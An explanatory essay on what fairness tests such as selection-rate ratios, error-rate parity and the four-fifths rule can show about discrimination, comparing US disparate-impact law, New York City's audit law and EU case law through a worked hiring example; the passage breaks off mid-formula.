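# What fairness tests can and cannot show about discrimination, and the case against fixed thresholds

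## What a fairness test measures and what counts as discrimination

A fairness test compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system may be a written exam, a scoring formula or a machine-learning model, and its decisions may concern jobs, loans, school places or bail. The tester chooses a quantity, such as the share of applicants who pass, and compares it across groups. In the most basic version, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the tester compares a single estimate, such as the difference between two groups' pass rates, with a threshold chosen beforehand.

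Governments have begun to require such tests. New York City, for example, prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that such rules require an audit but give little guidance on how to judge its evidence. People often take a small gap between groups to mean that the system does not discriminate, and a large one to mean that it does. Whether either conclusion is sound depends on what the gap measures and what counts as discrimination.

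### A hiring tool and 600 applicants

Suppose a company receives 600 applications for warehouse jobs, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. A screening tool scores each application and passes those above a cut-off to an interviewer. Suppose also, unrealistically, that somebody knows which applicants are qualified, meaning that they could do the work well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
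| Qualified applicants | 200 | 60 |
| Qualified and selected | 160 | 48 |
| Unqualified and selected | 40 | 28 |
| All selected | 200 | 76 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. It is 200/400, or 50%, for group A and 76/200, or 38%, for group B, a difference of 12 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Here it is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, a little under the 0.8 that US agencies have used as a rule of thumb since 1978.

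The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. It is 160/200 for group A and 48/60 for group B, or 80% in both. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects. It is 40/200 for group A and 28/140 for group B, or 20% in both.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, before any judgment about its cause or fairness. Parity means a disparity of zero, or one small enough to pass a given test. The same tool, applied to the same people, shows a disparity of 12 percentage points in selection rates and perfect parity in error rates. The two results differ because the base rate, the share of each group that is truly qualified, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

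### Three families of metric

G stands for an applicant's group, Y for whether the applicant is qualified (1 if so, 0 if not), and D for the decision (1 if the tool selects the applicant, 0 if not). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the tool selects an applicant, given that the applicant belongs to group A.

**Equal selection rates**, which computer scientists call demographic parity or statistical parity, require

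P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The formula does not include applicants' qualifications. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, ties the use of this metric to one of two assumptions. Either the data misrepresent the world, as when a biased record makes capable applicants look weak, or the data are accurate but the situation they record is unjust. If neither holds, unequal selection rates may be a poor indicator of unfairness.

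**Equal error rates**, or equalized odds, require the groups to match among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires the match only where y = 1, so that qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they come from. Both versions rely on Y being a good measure of what the employer cares about. This is a serious worry in hiring, because an employer usually knows how people performed only if it hired them, and often only through a supervisor's rating. If supervisors have underrated group B for years, a tool that reproduces their ratings can pass the test.

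**Equal accuracy of predictions**, or predictive parity, starts from the people whom the tool selected and asks how many of them turn out to be qualified:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

The hiring tool fails this test. Of the applicants it selects, 160 out of 200 (80%) are qualified in group A, but only 48 out of 76 (63%) in group B. An interviewer would find a larger share of weak candidates among those selected from group B (37%, against 20% for group A) and might conclude that the tool favours group B, while somebody looking at selection rates would conclude that it favours group A.

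When base rates differ, a tool generally cannot satisfy all of these conditions at once. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) credits Chouldechova (2017) with proving a result of this kind, which allows only narrow exceptions, and Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point to several other proofs. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus its base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their selection rates will therefore differ unless the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified people.

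In the example, matching group A's 50% would mean selecting 100 people from group B, which has only 60 qualified applicants, so at least 40 of those selected would be unqualified. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand, because the data don't determine this. *Causal Humility* (2026) makes the general point that a statistical criterion of fairness contains a normative choice about which distributions, errors or forms of treatment ought to be equal.

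Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give this choice a precise form. Many of the metrics, they show, are instances of one condition, conditional parity: among people who share some attribute Z, the outcome must not depend on the group. In symbols,

P(D = 1 | Z = z, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Z = z, G = B).

Without Z, the condition is equal selection rates. If Z is true qualification, the condition is equalized odds. Z could also be seniority, department or a test score. The choice matters because the decision-maker may treat people differently based on whatever Z includes. Ritov and colleagues warn that if Z contains a stand-in for the group, such as the postcode in a segregated city, the requirement becomes meaningless.

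### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers use a different vocabulary, which developed around reasons and justifications. Under Article 2 of the European Union's Directive 2000/43/EC, *Concept of discrimination* (2000), direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another is, has been or would be in a comparable situation, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines indirect discrimination in much the same way but also covers other protected characteristics. Under that section, an employer avoids liability by showing that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving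 a legitimate aim.

The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Disparate treatment depends on motive, which a court can sometimes infer from the difference in treatment.

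If the warehouse company's tool took group membership as an input and deducted points for group B, that would be direct discrimination. If it deducted points for gaps in employment history, and such gaps were more common in group B, the question would be whether it discriminated indirectly. The distinction affects which defences are available, because Title VII does not let an employer answer a claim of intentional discrimination by pleading business necessity. Title VII also bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. If A and B were racial groups, an American company therefore could not lawfully bring the impact ratio up to 1 by lowering the cut-off for group B alone.

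### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact entered American law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits a practice that excludes Black workers, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that the practice relates to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case that reaches trial now goes through three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

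The person complaining must first establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require the other side to respond. An applicant from group B would have to demonstrate that a particular employment practice, such as the deduction for employment gaps, causes a disparate impact. The figures of 50% and 38% would not be enough by themselves. The statute makes one exception: if she can show that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for opaque scoring models. If the company shows that the practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

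If the prima facie case stands, the company must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might produce records showing that applicants with long gaps perform worse in the warehouse. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce some evidence of a justification and left the burden of persuasion with the worker, but Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991.

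A company that proves business necessity can still lose if the applicant shows that the company refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves its purpose equally well with a smaller disparity. For example, a short practical test might predict performance as well as employment history does and exclude fewer people from group B. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution requires a narrower reading of all three steps, confining liability to practices that suggest likely intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the office's opinion does not amend Title VII.

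### What the numbers leave open

Several different histories could have produced the same selection rates, impact ratio and error rates in the table of 600 applicants. A manager may have told the software vendor to deduct points from everyone in group B, and without the deduction the tool would have selected 54 of the group's 60 qualified applicants rather than 48. That would be direct discrimination, even though the true positive rates match exactly. The tool may instead penalise employment gaps that have no bearing on the work, which would make a strong case of indirect discrimination. Or it may reward a forklift licence that fewer people in group B hold, in which case the company has a good justification if the job is driving a forklift. The company may also have found its group B applicants at a job fair that attracted beginners, so that much of the disparity reflects who applied.

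A fairness metric describes outcomes. Whether those outcomes are discriminatory depends on why they arose and whether there is an adequate justification for them. In an American discrimination case, a comparison of selection rates supplies part of the prima facie case but very little of what follows. Error rates can show somewhat more. If a tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, it is evidently related to the job, provided that the company has measured qualification honestly. But error rates do not show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Title VII itself distinguishes imbalance from wrongdoing, providing that nothing in it requires an employer to give a group preferential treatment merely because of a numerical imbalance in the workforce.

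Ritov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an American Civil Liberties Union figure showing that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. They argue that this ratio alone cannot establish that the police targeted Black people, because rates of cannabis use might differ. It also cannot rule out targeting. Settling the question would require measuring cannabis use and then deciding whether use is the right thing to hold constant.

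In the first step of Jafta and colleagues' audit protocol, a regulator, together with domain experts and the people affected, declares who counts as comparable before anyone examines the outcomes. This is not a statistical decision. The same variable can justify a disparity in one task and be the source of unfairness in another. Their example is location, which is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, because properties in deserts and rainy regions face different physical risks, but not a legitimate reason to lower someone's credit score for living in a poor neighbourhood.

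Real audits often lack the information needed to get this far. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found disparities at several stages of recruitment. But the agency's data did not include applicants' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of records lacked gender. The auditors could not separate the effects of the applicant pool, the software platform and the human staff, so they presented the disparities as evidence of differential outcomes and possible fairness risks, and did not attribute them to any one part of the system.

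### From parity to innocence, from disparity to guilt

People who read a fairness test as a verdict make one of two inferences. If the groups fare about equally, they infer that the system does not discriminate. Fairlearn quotes a counterexample from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company has treated the groups differently, and the carelessly chosen recruits will go on to have a worse track record. If one group fares much worse, these readers infer that the system discriminates. The forklift licence is a counterexample to this second inference.

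Counterexamples show only that neither inference is certain, which few defenders of fairness tests would deny. They don't show how reliable each inference is. Parity is good evidence that a system does not discriminate if discriminating systems seldom pass the test, and disparity is good evidence of discrimination if other systems seldom fail it. A test might support one inference well and the other badly, and the strength of either conclusion also depends on how common discrimination is among the systems tested. An impact ratio of 0.76 would be strong evidence against the warehouse company's tool if nearly every tool that does not discriminate scored above 0.8 with similar applicants, but it would be very little evidence if half of those tools scored below 0.8.

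## The case for a fixed numerical threshold

Nobody knows those proportions for hiring tools in general, and an agency that had to estimate them for each tool would examine very few. The argument for a fixed threshold starts from this difficulty. If a regulator publishes one number in advance, anyone who can count applicants can check whether a tool meets it.

### What a published number offers

Checking the warehouse company's tool against a threshold of 0.8 requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, not knowledge of who was qualified. The tool selects 50% of group A, so it must select at least 40% of group B, or 80 of that group's 200 applicants. It selects 76, so it fails. The company can work this out on the day the tool finishes scoring, without waiting for a complaint, and can ask the vendor to guarantee the ratio in the contract. If the standard were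 instead whether the disparity is reasonable in the circumstances, the company and the vendor would need legal advice, and lawyers might disagree about the answer.

A common number also lets people compare audits. Without one, each auditor chooses a tolerance, and an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to choose a generous one. Once the result is known, a company that scored 0.76 will argue for a limit of 0.75, and a rejected applicant will argue for 0.9. Publishing the number beforehand prevents this. Jafta and colleagues reject applying the same threshold to different tasks, but they accept committing early, since their own protocol requires deciding who is comparable before anyone looks at outcomes.

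A fixed threshold still lets people choose what they measure against it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, who could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population. An employer could also pool several jobs, or lengthen the period, until its ratio improves. To make the result hard to manipulate, a regulator would have to fix the population and the formula as well as the threshold.

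Finally, a fixed threshold helps agencies enforce the law. An agency that can investigate only a small fraction of employers can use a ratio to start with those showing the largest disparities. The US government adopted its threshold largely for this reason.

### The text of 1978

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, several federal agencies enforced the ban on employment discrimination and issued different guidelines on the tests that employers gave to applicants. In 1978 four of them agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The four agencies were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor.

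Section 4(D) of the Guidelines sets out the four-fifths rule. The agencies will "generally" regard a group's impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparity that an employer must justify. If the ratio is higher, they generally will not. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, quote the agencies' description of the ratio as a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for keeping their attention on "serious discrepancies" in hiring and promotion.

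The same paragraph lists exceptions in both directions. A ratio of four-fifths or more can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Suppose the warehouse company's tool had selected 80 people from group B, just enough for a ratio of 0.8. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap of 10 percentage points or more would arise by luck only about 2% of the time with this many applicants. An agency that thought the gap large enough to matter could therefore still pursue the company. It could also pursue the company for discouraging people in group B from applying, because those who would have failed might then be missing from the figures.

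A ratio below four-fifths, on the other hand, may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants untypical. The company that met its group B applicants at a job fair for beginners might rely on the recruiting exception. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. An employer could otherwise avoid the rule by not keeping the required records, so the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure if the employer has fewer workers from the group than the labour market would suggest.

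The best-known fixed threshold in discrimination law was therefore a default that agencies could depart from for listed reasons. A defender can reply that a sensible threshold should work this way, because an employer can check most of the reasons in advance. But the exceptions make the rule less predictable. The text does not define significance "in practical terms", so an employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 and thousands of applicants could not be sure it had passed.

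### Why employers wanted to pass

Falling below four-fifths was expensive because an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to justify it, usually with a validation study. Such a study shows, by the professional standards of industrial psychologists, that a test measures something the job requires. In one kind, researchers follow a group of recruits and check whether those with higher scores do better work. The agencies did not ask for a study if a procedure had no adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim write that because validation was technically complex and costly, employers had strong incentives to avoid triggering scrutiny.

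This is why employers came to treat the ratio as a safe harbour, a standard that protects whoever meets it. One advantage of this arrangement is that an employer afraid of a costly study will calculate its own selection rates and look for tests that exclude fewer people, without the agency having to send anyone to make it do so. But the arrangement also rewards employers for reaching the number by any means, including tuning a model until it passes.

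The safe harbour gave employers less protection than many of them thought. The agencies were describing how they would use their own powers, and according to Raghavan and Kim, the Guidelines expressly did not apply to the resolution of individual complaints. A rejected applicant could still sue an employer with a ratio of 0.85, and the employer could not defend itself by saying that the EEOC would not have acted.

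Lawyers also speak of a safe harbour for employers that fail the ratio. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), courts had long accepted validation by the methods in the Guidelines as a form of proof. Employers could use the threshold to see when they needed a defence and the rest of the Guidelines to build one.

### From rule of thumb to software metric

Federal efforts against systemic employment discrimination receded after the 1970s, and the ratio came to matter less to the agencies. Computer scientists then took it up. Watkins and colleagues trace the change to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, which defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if

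P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) ≤ 0.8,

where A is the majority group and D = 1 is the favourable decision.

Watkins and colleagues compare this metric with section 4(D), which it appears to translate, and find several changes. Federal agencies had regarded a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but the metric defines a low ratio as disparate impact. It also drops the rule's exceptions and extends its scope from employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, and from race, sex and ethnic group to any attribute with two values.

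The comparison group also changed. Section 4(D) compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, while the metric always compares the minority with the majority. If the warehouse tool had selected 38% of group A, the larger group, and 50% of group B, the Guidelines' ratio would be 0.76 and the agencies would have evidence of adverse impact against group A. The metric would be 0.50/0.38, or 1.32, and the tool would pass. A ratio of exactly 0.8 also passes under the Guidelines but fails under the metric.

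Programmers built the metric into widely used fairness toolkits. AI Fairness 360, an open-source library from IBM, has a function named "disparate_impact" that returns the ratio. Watkins and colleagues distinguish three current meanings of the term: a body of law, a court's or regulator's finding that somebody has broken that law, and a ratio calculated from a table. An engineer who obtains 0.85 can truthfully report that the software found no disparate impact, and a customer may take this for a legal conclusion. Raghavan and Kim find that developers and practitioners often cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of a tool's compliance with discrimination law. They argue that this is a mistake because the four-fifths rule has never been a legal rule.

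The confusion of names is a weak argument against thresholds as such. Fairlearn's toolkit calls a similar quantity the demographic parity ratio, a name that implies no legal conclusion. The loss of the exceptions is more serious, because a function that receives only decisions and group labels cannot account for the company recruiting at a job fair or discouraging people from applying. The part of the 1978 rule that was easiest to program therefore depended most on the rest of the rule.

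### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, gave the impact ratio an official role in software audits. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, an independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by dividing each category's rate by the highest category's rate, as in the Guidelines. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the rates and ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the number of people whose category is unknown.

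Many tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. The auditor of such a tool uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This makes audits easier to compare, but the published ratio may have little to do with the employer's decisions. For example, a company that interviews only the top tenth of applicants will publish figures about the top half.

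Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and its rules do not mention 0.8 as a limit. Employers face penalties for failing to commission an audit, publish the summary or notify candidates. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although it might well face a claim under other discrimination laws. The warehouse company would have to disclose its ratio of 0.76, and readers would judge it for themselves.

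Auditors in New York all use one formula, which makes their figures easy to produce and compare even though the city sets no pass mark. A threshold would add predictability and protection against changing the standard after the results are known. A New York employer with a ratio of 0.76 has neither benefit, and readers may apply a threshold of 0.8 anyway because it is the only number most people have heard of.

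### How courts treat the ratio

American judges have declined to make the four-fifths rule a legal test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Supreme Court opinion noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Stagi* (2010), a case against Amtrak, a federal appeals court found the rule "not particularly persuasive", at least as a requirement for a prima facie case.

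*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the Boston police department's testing of officers' hair for drugs. More than 98% of Black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. The difference was still statistically significant over eight years of tests, and the appeals court held that the Black officers had made a prima facie case. The court wrote that the four-fifths rule might be a helpful benchmark in some circumstances, but that judges should not treat it as generally decisive.

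A low ratio does not guarantee a prima facie case either. Raghavan and Kim report that some courts have accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough, while others have found it insufficient, particularly when the samples were small. They imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the same ratio would have counted against men. Courts therefore prefer tests of statistical significance, which take account of the number of applicants. Such a test would treat the two firms differently, but it would not give a clear answer even for the larger one. By a chi-squared test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that firm's about 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

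So a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The number doesn't define discrimination, but judges still use fixed numbers. Raghavan and Kim write that courts ask whether a disparity is significant at a conventional cut-off such as 10%, 5% or 1%, which are also round numbers that somebody chose. Significance testing also leaves room for discretion. Watkins and colleagues point out that two reliable tests can occasionally disagree about the same data, and the judge then has to decide between them on the facts of the case.

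### The ratio as a first screen

A defender of the four-fifths rule can accept everything the courts have decided, because courts and agencies have different jobs. By the time a judge considers the ratio, both parties have hired experts and gathered records, so the court has little reason to rely on a crude measure. An agency has to decide which of many employers to examine that closely. Watkins and colleagues, who are sharp critics of the rule, describe its users as regulators with limited resources, working outside the courts.

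A screen can be useful even when most of the tools it flags do not discriminate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hiring tools discriminate, and that 70% of those 100 score below 0.8, as do 20% of the other 900. The screen would flag 250 tools, of which 70 discriminate. Treating the result as a verdict would be a serious mistake, since 180 of the 250 accused employers would be innocent. But an agency with time for 100 investigations would expect to find 28 discriminating tools if it chose at random from the flagged tools, compared with 10 if it chose at random from all 1,000.

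The figures are invented, and the defence works only if they are roughly right. If tools that discriminate scored below 0.8 no more often than other tools, the screen would only waste the agency's time on a particular set of employers. The defence also depends on how the agency treats the tools that pass, 30 of which discriminate in the example. If the agency takes a pass as a reason to look elsewhere first, those 30 remain open to complaints and lawsuits. But if it treats a pass as clearance, it is using the screen as a verdict. The Guidelines came close to this by not requiring validation from employers without an adverse impact.

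The case for this particular ratio is weaker than the case for having a screen. Dividing one percentage by another was convenient in 1978, but a spreadsheet can now run a significance test on the same four figures just as easily. The size of a disparity still matters, because a very large employer can fail a significance test over a difference that hardly affects anyone. An agency could screen for disparities that are both large and unlikely to be due to chance. That would keep most of the benefits of a published number, and it is close to what section 4(D) already provides when its ratio and exceptions are read together.

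### The rescission of the Guidelines

The federal government is withdrawing the text that made the number official. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued the opinion reported in *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional* (Appel, 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC's chair cited that opinion in July and indicated that the commission would take up the issues in a future proposal. The EEOC's agenda for the year projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027.

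On 16 October the White House received two rules for review, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department, that would each rescind the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission was close to abandoning the Guidelines. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* still listed both rules as pending on 22 October and showed no matching rule from the Labor Department. Neither agency appears to have published a final rule by early December.

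The EEOC can act quickly because the Guidelines were never binding law. EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that Title VII lets the commission issue legislative regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The rest of its guidance interprets the statute, and agencies can generally withdraw an interpretation without asking for public comment.

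For the same reason, rescission would not change an employer's liability. Workers could still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and employers could still plead business necessity. National Law Review notes that employers would lose the agreed method of proving that defence, and it is unclear whether courts would still treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.85 would also lose the federal agencies' written assurance that they would generally not pursue it.

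A separate EEOC proposal might affect the ratio more. It would end the duty to keep records that let people analyze selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and nobody can calculate an impact ratio without them. New York City's employers would still need the data, because the city's rules define the ratio independently of the Guidelines.

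## The case for judging each disparity in its context

Withdrawing the Guidelines would leave American employers without an official figure for how large a disparity is too large. Employers in the European Union have never had one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) defend the European approach in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. They argue that a disparity is a reason to investigate further, and that whether it is too large depends on the system's purpose, the harm it can do and the number of people it affects.

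An example from Raghavan and Kim illustrates why the type of decision matters. A highly selective employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, while a less selective one hires 90% and 73%. Only the selective employer fails the four-fifths rule, because its impact ratio is 0.75 and the other's is 0.81. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, the selective employer hires 5 fewer than it would at its white hiring rate, and the other hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim think it is hard to say whether the less selective employer is worse without knowing more about the job and the selection procedure.

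### Why EU law has no fixed number

The EU's directives on discrimination set general requirements, which each member state then writes into its own law. Wachter and colleagues argue that the drafters deliberately set no numerical threshold. The seriousness of a disparity depends on what people lose, whether they belong to a minority, and whether the disparity continues an older injustice in that country, so no single threshold could suit every case. Judges instead decide each case on its facts, an approach Wachter and colleagues call "contextual equality".

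Under the directives, a claimant must show that a practice would put people in her group at a "particular disadvantage". Wachter and colleagues divide this into the nature of the harm, its severity for each person, and its significance, meaning how many people in the group are harmed compared with others in a similar situation. Significance matters more than severity, so a minor harm can qualify if it affects many people. If the warehouse company's tool delayed interviews by a week for applicants with employment gaps, a court could find a particular disadvantage if this affected most of group B and hardly anyone in group A.

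A claimant may not need statistics. In *Schnorbus*, the European Court of Justice considered a German rule that favoured applicants who had completed military service. Only men had to serve, so the court thought the disadvantage to women was obvious.

When the court has relied on figures, it has usually described them in words, such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. A few judgments contain percentages. The court found prima facie discrimination in two cases where women made up about 87% of the part-time workers disadvantaged by a rule, and in *Moreno* it accepted 80%. One of the court's legal advisers thought 60% would probably be too low.

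An example from Wachter and colleagues shows the problem with turning these cases into an 80% threshold. A company has 100 white employees and 10 Black employees, and it takes a benefit away from all 10 Black employees. It could get below 80% by also taking the benefit from three white employees. Black employees would then make up 10 of the 13 people who lost it, or 77%, even though 97% of white employees kept it. Looking only at who loses out worked tolerably well in cases about sex, because women are about half the population, but it would give a small minority very little protection.

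### The figures in *Seymour-Smith*

Comparing rates within each group avoids this problem. The European Court of Justice recommended that comparison in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). In 1985 the British government had begun requiring employees to work for an employer for two years, rather than one, before they could claim unfair dismissal. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about 15 months, and a tribunal refused to hear their claims. They argued that the rule indirectly discriminated against women because fewer women than men had two years' service.

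In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The court heard three proposals for deciding whether such a gap was large enough to need justifying. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should count if the statistics were significant, covered the whole workforce and reflected a long-term pattern. The British government argued that the difference should have to be marked. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance.

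Using a phrase from its earlier cases, the court said national judges should ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the requirement. On the face of it, the 1985 figures did not show this. But the court added that a smaller disparity could also be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. That makes sense, because a gap that recurs year after year is unlikely to be a chance fluctuation in the labour market, as a single year's gap may be. The court left British judges to decide whether the statistics were reliable and what to conclude from them.

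The final British judgment, the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), includes the agreed figures. This table shows them for every other year, with the gap and ratio calculated from them.

| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| 1987 | 75.3% | 67.1% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
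| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 |

Nobody disputed these numbers, but the judges disagreed about whether the disparity was large enough. The High Court found that it was not considerable. The Court of Appeal gave weight to its persistence up to 1991 and found it large enough. In the House of Lords, Lord Slynn agreed with the High Court, while a majority that included Lord Nicholls and Lord Goff agreed with the Court of Appeal. The government still won because the majority accepted its justification for the rule.

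The judges also had to choose which rates to compare, and the choice affected how large the disparity looked. Women were 89% as likely as men to qualify, but 38% more likely not to qualify. The EU court had recommended considering both the people who qualified and those who didn't, but it then quoted only the percentages who qualified. The requirement would have passed the four-fifths rule, which also compares success rates, because 89% is above the rule's 80% threshold.

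### Conditional demographic disparity

If judges are to weigh disparities case by case, somebody has to give them figures they can use. Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which the operators of automated systems would report routinely. Take the applicants who share some attribute R, such as the job they applied for. Let S be group B's share of those whom the tool selected, and N its share of those whom the tool rejected. Group B is at a disadvantage among these applicants if

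N > S.

Suppose that the 600 warehouse applicants had applied for two different jobs.

| | Group A: applied | Group A: selected | Group B: applied | Group B: selected | B's share of selected (S) | B's share of rejected (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 300 | 180 | 90 | 54 | 23% | 23% |
| Driving | 100 | 20 | 110 | 22 | 52% | 52% |
| Both jobs | 400 | 200 | 200 | 76 | 28% | 38% |

Across both jobs, group B accounts for 38% of the rejected applicants but only 28% of the selected ones. Within each job the two shares are equal, because the tool selects 60% of applicants for packing jobs and 20% of applicants for driving jobs from either group. The overall disparity arises because more than half of group B applied to be drivers, compared with a quarter of group A. Equal shares within a job mean equal selection rates, so this is a case of Ritov and colleagues' conditional parity.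 Wachter and colleagues differ in wanting operators to report the size of the disparity without a pass or a fail.

An operator who checks enough attributes will find some disparities by chance. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest averaging a group's shares of accepted and rejected applicants across subgroups, such as departments, giving more weight to those with more applicants. They apply this to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women made up 32% of the applicants admitted and 46% of those rejected. After conditioning on department, the figures were 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women. This average can hide a department that treats women badly if another treats them well, so Wachter and colleagues would test a subgroup separately if there was good reason to suspect bias before anyone saw the figures.

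They prefer this summary to a significance test because it shows the size of the disparity. When a system makes decisions about millions of people, even a trivial disparity is likely to be statistically significant.

Judges still have to make most of the decisions. In the warehouse case, a judge would have to decide whether it is fair to compare only people who applied for the same job. If the company had steered group B towards driving, that comparison would hide the discrimination. Comparing only applicants with equal employment gaps would be worse if the tool penalises such gaps, because those applicants would fare equally and the statistics would not show the effect of the practice that the claimant was complaining about. The judge would also have to decide whom the practice affects, whether the remaining disparity is too large, and whether the company can justify it. Wachter and colleagues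 want courts and regulators to make these decisions because developers lack the democratic legitimacy to do so.

### True differences and errors of estimation

British courts treat statistics in much the same way. Judges often resist thresholds of statistical significance because they do not want to depend too heavily on data, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025). How much a disparity matters depends on the comparison, although a smaller disparity is less likely to lead to a legal inquiry. Claimants must show that a practice causes their group's disadvantage, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* that they do not have to prove why it does.

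Sargeant and Magnusson regard a disparity as a reason to consider whether discrimination has occurred. They give it little legal weight until somebody has asked whether the groups truly differ in some legitimate respect. Their own proposal, conditional estimation parity, separates true differences from a model's mistakes. Let p be a borrower's true probability of repaying a loan and q the model's estimate of it, so that the error is q − p. If G is the borrower's group and L stands for legitimate characteristics, such as income, the condition is

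E[q − p | L, G] = E[q − p | L],

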